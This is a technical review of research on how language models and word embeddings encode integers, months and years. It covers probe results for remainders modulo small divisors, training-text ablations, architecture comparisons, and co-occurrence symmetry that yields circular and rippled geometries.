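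For embeddings in general, let $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ be the variance within classes along the narrowest and the widest direction. Fu and colleagues show that the best Fisher ratio satisfies

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N\,(T-1)\,s_{\max}} \ \le\ \text{best ratio} \ \le\ \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,s_{\min}},$$

provided that the embeddings have at least $T-1$ coordinates and some scatter in every direction. The spectrum fixes $\Phi_T$, but because it adds up power over all coordinates, it does not fix $s_{\min}$ or $s_{\max}$. The upper bound is $(T-1)\,s_{\max}/s_{\min}$ times the lower one. When the scatter is very uneven, the same spike is compatible with easily readable remainders and with unreadable ones, depending on whether the class averages differ along a narrow direction or a wide one.

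### What zero power rules out

The other half of the theorem concerns embeddings with no power at period $T$. By the relation above, their class averages are all equal, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can beat chance. This is true of probes that researchers fit in the usual way, but some other linear rules can beat chance.

The exact result is in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from embeddings. It proves that the classes have equal average embeddings if and only if no linear predictor does better than a constant one under any convex loss. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and the penalties that logistic regression uses are convex. For a convex loss, the average penalty over a class is at least the penalty for the average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction over a class equals its prediction at the class average. If the class averages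 are equal, every class gets the same average prediction, so a constant predictor with that value does at least as well. A logistic regression fitted to such embeddings makes the same prediction for all of them.

Accuracy, however, is not a convex loss, so a linear rule can beat chance even when the class averages are equal. Suppose one coordinate has the values −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2 for the integers 0 to 5. The even numbers have −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2, so both averages are zero and there is no power at period 2. Logistic regression gives every number a 50% probability of being odd, but the linear rule "odd if the value is above zero" is right for four of the six. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* about scores that rank items. Some linear scores can remain informative when the averages are equal, although a logistic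 probe fitted to the optimum gives the same output for everything in its training data.

Equal averages do even less to stop nonlinear probes. According to a theorem in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), polynomials of degree $k$ cannot predict the class better than a constant if the averages of all products of up to $k$ coordinates are the same in every class. In the example with six integers, the squares of the values average 2 in both classes, but the cubes average 2 for even numbers and −2 for odd ones. A cubic probe can use that difference, and the sign of $x^3 - 2x$ classifies all six correctly.

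The circle of period 10 is a more relevant example because language models have such circles. It has no power at periods 5 or 2. On this circle, 3 is opposite 8 and 4 is opposite 9, so each of the five classes for $T = 5$ has its average at the centre. A linear probe for the remainder on division by 5 therefore stays at chance, even though another linear probe can read the last digit perfectly, and the last digit determines that remainder. So when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in another form.

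### Removing one kind of context at a time

Spikes can exist without readable remainders, so experiments are needed to find out what produces the remainders. Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then trained the same network again under conditions that each removed some of the text's information about numbers. Every embedding had 1,024 coordinates, and the probes covered the integers from 0 to 999.

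With the original text, kappa was 96.1% for odd versus even, 63.5% for remainders by 5 and 85.4% for last digits. It seems odd that last digits are easier to read than remainders by 5, because the last digit determines the remainder. A kappa of 85.4% means that the last digit is read correctly 87% of the time, so the remainder by 5 could be worked out at least that often, but a probe fitted directly to remainders by 5 is right only 71% of the time. The circle of period 10 may explain this. It separates 3 from 8, which helps to identify the last digit, but a probe for remainders by 5 has to put them in one class. That probe can use only the power at periods 5 and 5/2, and the differences between 3 and 8 count as scatter.

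For remainders after division by 4, kappa was 34.9%, only slightly above the 33.3% that a probe could reach by detecting only whether a number is odd or even. That would narrow the four possible remainders to two, so a guess between them would be right half the time. For remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, the probes stayed near chance.

The altered conditions had these results for last digits:

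| Training condition | What it removes | Kappa for $T = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Nothing | 85.4% |
| Swap Numbers | The link between numbers and the words around them | 28.8% |
| One number per segment | Contact between numbers, and more distant text | 45.0% |
| Two numbers per segment | Contact among more than two numbers, and more distant text | 53.0% |
| Eight numbers per segment | Contact among more than eight numbers, and more distant text | 77.2% |
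| Context of 2 tokens | Everything except one adjacent token | 40.6% |
| Context of 4 tokens | Everything outside a window of 4 | 47.4% |
| Context of 8 tokens | Everything outside a window of 8 | 51.7% |
| Context of 64 tokens | Everything outside a window of 64 | 72.0% |
| Unigram Replace | Every relation between a number and its context | Chance |

Swap Numbers keeps every word of a passage in place but replaces its number tokens with a run of number tokens from other documents, in their original order, so a recipe might get its quantities from a football report. Sequences such as 1, 2, 3 or 2010, 2011, 2012 survive, but numbers lose their connection to the surrounding words, such as that between 350 and "oven". Kappa falls by about two thirds but stays above zero, so the order of numbers in text carries some information about their last digits even when the surrounding words don't match.

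The segmented conditions leave the text unchanged but limit what the model can use. Fu and colleagues cut each sequence halfway between numbers, so that every segment contains at most one, two or eight number tokens, depending on the condition, and block attention between segments. With one number per segment, a model can learn about 350 only from the words near it. This link between numbers and words is enough to produce readable remainders, with a kappa of 45.0% on last digits and 85.9% on odd versus even.

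Limiting the context to a few tokens gives a similar result. In a window of two tokens, the model sees each number beside a single neighbour, and kappa is already 40.6%. One neighbour could reveal a last digit in English ordinals, for example, because writers put "st" after 1, 21 and 31, "nd" after 2, 22 and 32, "rd" after 3, 23 and 33, and "th" after most other numbers. Prices and clock times also favour certain endings. Nobody has measured how much each of these habits contributes, so the ordinals are only an illustration.

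Fu and colleagues credit contact between numbers for the rise from one number per segment to eight. This is probably right in part, but a segment with eight numbers also contains more words. In a passage full of figures, a segment with one number may be only a few tokens long. The windows have the opposite problem, because a longer window adds numbers as well as words. Swap Numbers is a cleaner test, because it changes neither the length of the context nor how many numbers it contains. Isolating the effect of contact would require comparing segments of equal length with different counts of numbers.

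Even with this uncertainty, the experiments rule out the idea that readable remainders come from how often each number occurs. All the conditions preserve those frequencies, yet kappa ranges from 85.4% down to chance. The text favours readable remainders through the company that numbers keep, and several kinds of company contribute. (The model trained on the original text also learned addition faster in later fine-tuning than the one trained with Unigram Replace.)

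In the Transformer, power at periods 2, 5 and 10 and the accuracy of the probes all rose gradually from the start of training. This also counts against the idea that remainders become readable when a model suddenly learns to add, which might produce a jump like the one seen in small networks trained on modular addition. Accumulating statistics about context would be expected to produce a gradual rise, although a model could also learn arithmetic gradually.

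### The same text in different networks

Fu and colleagues then kept the text fixed and changed the network and the optimizer. They used AdamW, long the usual choice for language models, and Muon, a newer optimizer.

| Network | Kappa for $T = 10$ with Muon | With AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM, 12 layers | not reported | near chance |

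Muon makes last digits more readable in the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet. It makes them slightly less readable in Mamba-2, though that difference is small enough to be chance. The spectra of these six combinations of architecture and optimizer are nearly identical, so the text determines the spikes much more tightly than how well the remainders can be read.

Simple word embeddings score lower. On the same text, word2vec, which learns vectors by predicting words from their neighbours, reached 29.3%, and embeddings from a table of positive pointwise mutual information reached 27.1%. Neither method can add numbers, so remainders can become modestly readable without any arithmetic. But a Transformer restricted to one number per segment reached 45.0%, so a network that predicts each token from an ordered context learns more from the link between numbers and words than a method that only summarises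 which words occur near each other.

The LSTM is the clearest case of spikes without readable remainders. Its peaks are higher than the Transformer's, but its best Fisher ratio for period 10 is only about a hundredth as large. Its scatter within classes is 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest, so the bounds on the Fisher ratio barely constrain it. A 4-layer version also failed, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the cause is the network's design rather than a lack of capacity.

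They also found a partial remedy in residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, as in a Transformer. With these connections, the 12-layer LSTM reached a kappa of 85% for odd versus even and 39% for last digits, and the ratio between its widest and narrowest scatter fell to 1,048. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that stacks of LSTM layers without residual connections worked well up to 4 layers, barely with 6 and very poorly beyond 8. Poor training may partly explain the plain 12-layer LSTM's results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a stack of 4 layers should have been within the workable range.

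One plausible explanation is that the LSTM learned too little from context. Its tied embeddings receive a training signal directly from the predictions, but they can learn about last digits from it only if the hidden states make one number more likely than another in a given context. Otherwise, the embeddings would mainly learn frequency, which fits the close match between the LSTM's spectrum and the raw counts. In that case, the LSTM would not be a counterexample to the claim that the text forces the geometry. Comparing how well the two LSTMs predict numbers in context would test this explanation.

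Fu and colleagues cite the raw counts as another case of spikes without readable remainders, since a probe fitted to the counts stays at chance. This is little evidence about language models, because a count gives each number a single coordinate, and on a single axis a linear probe can assign each last digit only one interval. The probe could succeed only if all the numbers ending in 3 occurred with similar frequency, and numbers ending in 7 with a different one. The greater frequency of small numbers is enough to prevent that, since 3 occurs far more often than 903. Almost any single quantity would fail in the same way, whereas the LSTM fails even with 1,024 coordinates.

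### Large models, and remainders that the digits do not show

Fu and colleagues also probed the embeddings of eight published models, using every integer below 1,000 that is a single token in each model's vocabulary. There are 819 such integers for the GPT-2 models, 877 for Mamba and 999 or 1,000 for the others. The table gives kappa in percent and groups the divisors by how the remainder can be found from the decimal digits.

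| Model | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M parameters) | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
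| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which depend only on the last digit, can be read almost perfectly in every model. GPT-2 scores 99.9% on last digits, while the Transformer in the controlled experiments scores 85.4% despite having more than twice as many parameters. The Transformer's lower score is therefore probably due to the amount or kind of training, not the size of the model.

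The remainder by 4 depends on a number's last two digits, and the remainder by 8 on its last three. These remainders are harder to read from an embedding, and part of each score comes from easier remainders. A probe that could read only the remainder by 4 would get a kappa of 43% for the remainder by 8, so most of the models' scores show little beyond the remainder by 4.

Some of the negative scores are too large to be noise. For GPT-2 XL and divisor 7, a kappa of −12.8% corresponds to 3% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. A likely reason is that numbers with similar embeddings differ by 1, 10 or 100, and such numbers never have the same remainder when divided by 3, 7 or 9. A probe that generalizes from similar numbers will then systematically choose the wrong remainder.

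In such a model, the embedding may still determine the remainder. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* describes probes that recover the exact integer from its embedding in almost all the models surveyed. These probes pass the embedding through a learned projection and compare the result with a fixed scheme for encoding integers. The remainder can then be calculated from the integer; 365, for example, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The table shows only whether a linear probe can read the remainder from the embedding.

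The results for 3, 7 and 9 are difficult to explain from decimal notation. The remainder by 3 or 9 depends on the sum of all the digits, and there is no simple rule for 7. If an embedding were the sum of three vectors, one for each digit, it would record everything about how the number is written, but a probe fitted to find the remainder by 3 would stay near chance. Among the integers below 1,000 with any given remainder by 3, every digit is almost equally common in each position, so the average embeddings for the three remainders would be nearly the same. The same is true for 7 and 9. Adding a coordinate for the size of the number would not help either, since numbers with different remainders by 7 have nearly the same average size.

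DeepSeek-V3's embeddings must therefore contain something that depends on several digits jointly and repeats every 3, 7 or 9 integers. By the theorem they must have some power at those periods, although it need not be enough to form a visible peak. (The theorem is exact only when $N$ is a multiple of $T$, but for 7 one can drop the last six of the thousand integers.)

Text could still be the source, if "text" means more than notation and rounding. Multiplication tables, divisibility exercises and calendars all connect numbers that differ by multiples of 3 or 7. Some developers add such material deliberately. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a training collection in which generated mathematics problems, including number theory, make up 1.24% of the text by weight. Mamba 2.8B, which was trained on the Pile, has a kappa of 99.4% for remainders after division by 3, higher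 than the slightly larger Llama 3.2 3B and the much larger Falcon-Mamba 7B. The GPT-2 models, which were not trained on the Pile, are at or below chance. This suggests that such material may help, but the models also differ in design and in how much text they were trained on.

Model size seems to matter too. Fu and colleagues note that these remainders become readable in larger or newer models, and in the three Llama models kappa for divisor 3 rises from 34.3% to 73.7% and 99.8% as the models grow. If models trained on broadly similar text differ this much, the text does not guarantee that every model learns the remainders. It may be that only models with enough capacity to pick up weak regularities in the text learn them.

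A model may also learn to divide or factor numbers because this helps it predict mathematical text, and its embeddings may adapt to the calculation. The geometry would then come from an algorithm, even though the model learned that algorithm from text. If an explanation from text includes everything a model might learn to compute from text, it is no longer an alternative to the explanation from shared algorithms. An alternative needs a specific statistic of the text, such as how much more often two numbers occur together when they differ by a multiple of 7, and evidence that the statistic is large enough to produce the geometry.

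The available evidence does not connect these remainders with addition. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for every period from 1 to 150 to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B while it added two numbers. They recovered periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 clearly and periods 50 and 100 more diffusely, all of which fit decimal notation. The model failed when they explicitly asked it for sums modulo 7, 12 and 24. Remainders by 3 can be read almost perfectly from the embeddings of Llama 3 8B, a close relative, but they may be of no use in ordinary addition.

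Fu and colleagues also tested numbers of up to six digits, which span two or three tokens. They probed the hidden state at the last token, halfway through the network, in every model in the table except DeepSeek-V3. Kappa was at least 96% for remainders by 2, 5, 10 and 100 and at least 88% for remainders by 1,000, but at chance for remainders by 7. A remainder by 7 depends on every digit, so a model would have to combine all the tokens to represent it. The models do carry information from one token to the next, but evidently not in a form that lets the probe read this remainder.

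A probe may also be able to read the remainder of each of two numbers but not the remainder of their sum. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tests this in Llama 3.2 1B after fine-tuning on addition. At the position where the answer begins, a linear probe read the last digits of the two numbers with accuracies of 87.0% and 98.1%, but the last digit of their sum with only 12.7%, where chance is 10%. The model still got 94% of sums right for numbers of the lengths it had trained on. The probe's accuracy on the sum may be low partly because the model writes long answers from left to right, so it does not need the last digit when it begins. With additional training on numerical features, that accuracy rose to 84.8%, but the model still failed on numbers a few digits longer than those in its training.

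Researchers could test the explanation from text directly, at least for remainders by 3. The Pile's mathematics problems are a separate component, so researchers could train two models like Mamba 2.8B, one with that component and one without it, and fit the same probes to both.

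## Circles and rippled curves that follow from co-occurrence by distance

The experiments on readable remainders show that a number's embedding depends on the words and numbers that occur near it. The simplest way to record these neighbors is to count how often each pair of words occurs close together. Karkada and colleagues use a regularity in these counts to argue that text alone can put the months on a circle. After a correction for frequency, January and March occur together about as strongly as June and August, because both pairs are two months apart. This regularity is called translation symmetry, which means that moving both words along by the same number of steps leaves the strength of their co-occurrence about the same.

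### From counts to vectors

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur in the same short window of text, and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$ on its own. The normalized co-occurrence matrix has the entries

$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} .$$

An entry of $M^{\star}$ is zero if the two words occur independently and positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts. It lies between −2 and 2. For moderate values it is close to $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, the pointwise mutual information. For example, if a pair occurs together twice as often as chance predicts, the entry is 0.67 and the logarithm is 0.69.

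Training a model such as word2vec moves the vectors of words that occur together toward each other and pushes those of unrelated words apart. Karkada and others showed earlier that this training approximately solves a well-understood problem, which is to find the table $W$, with one row of $d$ coordinates per word, that minimizes $\|WW^{\top} - M^{\star}\|^2$. The inner product of two word vectors should therefore match the pair's entry in $M^{\star}$ as closely as possible.

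With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and far fewer coordinates per word, no table can match every entry of $M^{\star}$. The columns of the best $W$ are the $d$ eigenvectors of $M^{\star}$ with the largest positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word, that the matrix only rescales, and $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. The eigenvectors and their eigenvalues therefore determine the embedding up to a rotation.

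Real word2vec learns one table for words and another for their neighbours, and the text constrains only the product of the two. Stretching the first table and shrinking the second to compensate could therefore turn a circle into an ellipse without changing the product. The theory rules this out by assuming that training starts with the two tables in balance. Two tables can also represent negative eigenvalues, and the matrix for Wikipedia has about as many of those as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues ignore the negative part when they estimate their curves, so they predict the relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not the absolute size.

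### Why a ring gives circles

Suppose $L$ words form a ring, like the months, and the entry for words $i$ and $j$ is $c(i-j)$, where $c$ depends only on the distance around the ring. This function is the kernel. For four words the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} c(0) & c(1) & c(2) & c(1) \\ c(1) & c(0) & c(1) & c(2) \\ c(2) & c(1) & c(0) & c(1) \\ c(1) & c(2) & c(1) & c(0) \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above it, shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Multiplying it by a wave with the values $v_j = \exp(2\pi i k j/L)$, where the $i$ in the exponent is the imaginary unit, gives for word $m$

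$$\sum_{j} c(m-j)\, e^{2\pi i k j/L} \;=\; e^{2\pi i k m/L} \sum_{d} c(d)\, e^{-2\pi i k d/L} .$$

The step from left to right replaces $j$ with $m-d$. The sum on the right no longer contains $m$, so the matrix multiplies every value of the wave by the same factor. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, whatever the kernel. Since $c(d) = c(-d)$, the imaginary parts cancel and the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d} c(d) \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k d}{L}\right).$$

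The waves for $k$ and $L-k$ have the same eigenvalue, and they combine into a cosine and a sine. If the eigenvalue is positive, this pair gives word $j$ the two coordinates

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{L}}\,\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{L},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k j}{L}\right),$$

which is a point on a circle that the whole family goes around $k$ times. The symmetry fixes the circles, and the kernel fixes only their sizes. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the largest circle is the one that goes around once.

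Researchers usually look for such shapes with principal component analysis. It rotates the axes so that the first follows the direction in which the vectors vary most, the second the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. The months form a circle in the first two components. The third component rises and falls twice per year, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

### Sequences with two ends

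Years and integers form a line, so the matrix no longer wraps around, and the conditions at the ends of the line determine which frequencies are allowed. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for a kernel that decays exponentially, $c = \exp(-|x-y|/\sigma)$, with the whole sequence scaled to run from −1 to 1. The components alternate between sines and cosines, and they do not complete a whole number of cycles along the line. For the sines, the frequency $k$ must satisfy $\tan k = -\sigma k$. The variance along a component is proportional to $1/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$, so the lowest-frequency components again have the most variance.

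If $\sigma = 1$, co-occurrence falls to 37% of its starting value over half the sequence. The first three components complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles over the full sequence, and the second and third have 43% and 20% as much variance as the first. The first component is $\sin(2.03x)$, which rises through the middle three quarters of the sequence and bends back slightly near both ends. Plotting it against the second component gives an open, horseshoe-shaped loop. The third and later components add the ripples, so the ripples appear in three-dimensional plots but not in two-dimensional ones.

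Any two components plotted against each other trace a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Its general form is $x = A\sin(at)$, $y = B\sin(bt+\delta)$.

A linear probe can read a word's position from these waves even though no coordinate equals the position, because a sum of sines can approximate a straight line. For a ring cut open at one point, a probe that uses the $R$ slowest circles leaves at most about $6/(\pi^2R)$ of the variance in position unexplained, which is 12% for five circles and 6% for ten. Karkada and colleagues tested this rate on the years from 1900 to 2020, and the probe's training error fell as predicted. A probe can therefore read a year or a number without a separate coordinate for its value.

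### Months and years in real text

Karkada and colleagues tested the symmetry itself by counting how often words occur within 16 words of each other in the English Wikipedia of November 2023, giving more weight to closer pairs. The text has 2.72 billion words after cleaning. Co-occurrence between months depends mainly on the interval between them, and an exponential kernel wrapped around the year fits it well except when a month is paired with itself. This exception doesn't change the eigenvectors, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry of the matrix only raises all the eigenvalues equally.

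The resulting word vectors place the months on a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues left out May when they computed the axes, because "may" is usually a verb. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as one word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted Lissajous curves.

The years from 1700 to 2020 form the predicted open loop with ripples, apart from kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the war years appear with different words than neighbouring years do. These kinks support the explanation, because they occur where the text breaks the symmetry.

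The proofs cover word embeddings, so the match with language models is an empirical finding. Karkada and colleagues took hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 Google model, after prompts such as "The month of the year is January", and found the same circle for months and a similar curve for years. May stays out of place in every layer if the model is given the month without such a prompt. Adding the prompt makes this distortion fade from layer to layer, so the network improves on the representation it gets from the word alone.

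Gemma's hidden states for years also depart from the theory, since those for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another although the years are a century apart. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which gives the model each digit separately. Numbers with the same last digits can therefore have similar representations because of notation, even without co-occurrence.

### The month circle without month pairs

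Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months. They removed that information by setting $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, which makes all 144 of their entries in $M^{\star}$ zero. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 coordinates from the full matrix of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the deleted co-occurrences.

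The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose word $i$ is most common at time of year $t_i$, so that its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr),$$

where $g$ has a peak at zero and averages to zero over the year. Suppose also that two words occur independently once the time of year is given. Then the probability of the pair is the average over the year of the product of their probabilities. The terms with a single $g$ average to zero, which leaves

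$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\bigl(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr),$$

where $K(\Delta)$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$. The pair depends only on the interval between the two seasons, so in this model the symmetry follows from the shared influence of the calendar.

With $N$ seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the slow waves grow in proportion to $N$, while the deleted block stays the same size, so for large $N$ the deletion barely changes the leading eigenvectors. This result depends on the vectors having a limited number of coordinates. If their inner products matched every entry of the matrix, they would match the zeros too, and the months would lose their order. Vectors with 1,000 coordinates cannot reproduce these zeros, so they represent the months by the seasonal directions the months share with other words.

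A smaller test supports this account. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months from a co-occurrence matrix without month pairs, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of helper words.

Karkada and colleagues edited a table of counts, which is less demanding than training a language model on edited text. Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer on text with only one number per segment, and the last digits of numbers were still partly readable from its representations. Words that favour particular last digits may shape the representations of numbers in the way "ski" shapes that of December. In both cases, text can shape the geometry of a group whose members never appear together.

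### Chords, stars and family trees

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) generalize the ring result from shifts along a ring to any group, which is a set of reversible moves that contains every combination of its moves. If applying the same move to both words of a pair never changes their normalized co-occurrence, and the moves can carry any word in the family to any other, then the embedding consists of the group's irreducible representations. These are the smallest sets of coordinates that the moves mix only among themselves. For shifts on a ring, they are the cosine and sine pairs.

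They first repeated the test on months, with 17 million words of Wikipedia. Averaging the entries for each interval gave a kernel that accounted for 87% of the variance among the entries. Exact symmetry would give eigenvalues in equal pairs, but the first four were 2.17 and 1.59, then 0.88 and 0.76, so the largest circle is an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide. The median step from one month to the next was 31° on this ellipse and 66° on the second circle, compared with the 30° and 60° that the theory predicts.

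After a rotation to line up the axes, the cosine similarity between a month's predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when Storan and colleagues shuffled the month labels. The average was 0.90 before they filtered out uses of "may" as a verb. Both the vectors and the kernel came from the same 12-by-12 matrix, so the 0.96 measures how symmetric the text is and does not test whether training would produce these vectors.

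The music analysis uses the 24 major and minor triads in Bach's 371 chorales. The moves between chords are transposition, which shifts a chord up or down, and inversion, which reflects it and exchanges major with minor. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. The largest pair reproduces the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of keys in music theory, with a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels.

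Other researchers had found that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. Storan and colleagues looked for the source of this structure in 24 astronomy books. In four of them, all stargazing guides, objects close together in the sky also tend to occur together in the text, with correlations between co-occurrence and position of 0.22 to 0.45. In the Wikipedia sample, which is 130 times as large as the four guides combined, the correlation was 0.01, mostly because the names have other meanings there. Storan and colleagues chose the four guides because they showed this pattern, so such books may be unusual. But a symmetry can evidently be present in one kind of writing and not show up in a general sample, which is the most useful lesson for numbers.

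Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the argument to trees of concepts, where co-occurrence decays roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words. From this they derive components that first separate plants from animals, then birds from fish, and they find the same order in word embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. They conclude that a hierarchical arrangement need not reflect a mechanism dedicated to hierarchy. By the same reasoning, a circle need not reflect a mechanism for modular arithmetic, although a model may still use the circle for that purpose.

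### An illustration with a thousand integers

The same calculation shows how co-occurrence could give the integers both a smooth curve and decimal circles. The kernel here is invented for illustration and does not come from counts. Place the integers from 0 to 999 on a ring and let

$$c(d) = e^{-d/20} + \begin{cases} 0.05 & \text{if } d \text{ is a multiple of } 10,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

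The first term makes nearby numbers occur together more often. The second adds a small amount for pairs with the same last digit. On the scale of $M^{\star}$, a value of 0.05 means that two distant numbers with the same last digit occur together about 5% more often than they would by chance.

The eigenvalue for each wave is the sum of the contributions from the two terms. With $q = e^{-1/20}$ and $\theta = 2\pi k/1000$, the smooth term contributes very nearly

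$$\frac{1-q^2}{1-2q\cos\theta+q^2}.$$

The bonus applies at 100 distances around the ring. As with the bonus for round numbers, its terms add up at the decimal periods, where they contribute 100 × 0.05 = 5, and cancel at all other frequencies.

| Period | Smooth term alone | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| 100 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 10.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 5.26 |
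| 5 | 0.07 | 5.07 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 5.02 |

On a ring, the eigenvalue of a wave equals its power in the Fourier spectrum of the embeddings, so the last column also gives that spectrum. A 5% preference makes the power at period 10 about twenty times that of its neighbours. Periods 10/3 and 5/2 gain the same amount.

These spikes come with last digits that a linear probe can read. The bonus gives every number an additional component of length $\sqrt{0.05}$ along one of ten perpendicular directions, one for each last digit, so the probe can tell all ten digits apart.

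A bonus of 0.5 given only to pairs of multiples of ten, such as 200 and 500 in the same text, would also add exactly 5 to the power at each decimal period. But like the rounding bonus on single numbers, it would add only one direction and leave the last digits unreadable.

The illustration also shows why decimal circles are easy to miss. The waves of period 50 and longer form twenty circles, all larger than the circle of period 10, so that circle occupies the 41st and 42nd principal components, not counting the constant wave. A plot of the first three components would show only the slow curve, but a Fourier transform along the integers would show the decimal periods.

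A slow curve combined with decimal circles resembles the generalized helix, since a point moves along the curve while going around a smaller circle every ten integers. The match is not exact, because the helix has one coordinate that grows steadily with $n$. Actual integers lie on a line with two ends, where the first component of this kernel's smooth term would rise only from about 240 to 760 and fall on either side. The steady coordinate would have to combine many slow waves. A kernel that decays over hundreds of integers would give a straighter first component, so the distance over which numbers co-occur affects how closely the result resembles a helix.

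### Whether integers satisfy the condition

The uneven frequency of integers does not by itself break the symmetry, because $M^{\star}$ corrects for how common each number is. The symmetry fails if round numbers appear together more often than their individual frequencies predict. The pair 200 and 300 would then have a higher entry than 207 and 307, although both pairs are 100 apart. This seems likely, because writers often compare one rough figure with another. In practice, the entries for rare numbers are also noisy because their counts are small.

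Distance may also be the wrong measure. 20 is twice 10, while 920 is only about 1% larger than 910, so a text that mentions 910 may be more likely to mention 920 than a text that mentions 10 is to mention 20. If co-occurrence depends on the ratio between numbers, the symmetry holds along $\log n$, and the slow waves stretch out as the numbers grow. A function of the ratio alone could not produce a regular preference for the same last digit, so the decimal circles would need a separate source.

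Different uses of numbers follow different patterns. Days of the month stop at 31, so 30 and 31 appear together as dates but 31 and 32 do not. Clock times favour 15, 30 and 45. Prices such as 199 and 299 share a last digit, which resembles the bonus in the illustration, but prices favour 9 over other digits, so their co-occurrence depends on more than distance. A general text mixes these uses, and as with the stars, a regular kernel in one of them may disappear when they are combined.

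Karkada and colleagues measured the kernel for months and years, and Storan and colleagues for months, chords and stars. Neither measured it for the integers from 0 to 999, so the decay length of 20 and the bonus of 0.05 have no empirical support. Someone could measure it from counts alone by averaging $M^{\star}$ over all pairs of integers at each distance, looking for peaks at multiples of 10, and checking how much of the variation the average explains, as Storan and colleagues did for months. They would also need to check whether the peaks are as high for numbers ending in 3 or 7 as for those ending in 0. If only numbers ending in 0 contribute, the peaks arise because round numbers tend to occur together, and co-occurrence between pairs would not explain readable last digits.

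### Waves that any smooth data would give

Another reason for caution about sinusoids is that principal component analysis produces them from almost any data that vary smoothly along a sequence, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn (2023) named these waves phantom oscillations. In their commentary *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that smoothness in time or space is enough to produce them, so very different data can have similar components. The derivation for the ring shows that if neighbours resemble each other and distant points do not, the similarities depend mostly on distance, and the eigenvectors are therefore close to waves.

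Neuroscientists have encountered this problem in recordings of many neurons, where the leading components trace rotations over time. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) describes a control that shuffles the experimental conditions separately for each neuron. The rotations remained after shuffling, so they did not depend on how the neurons' responses to particular conditions were related.

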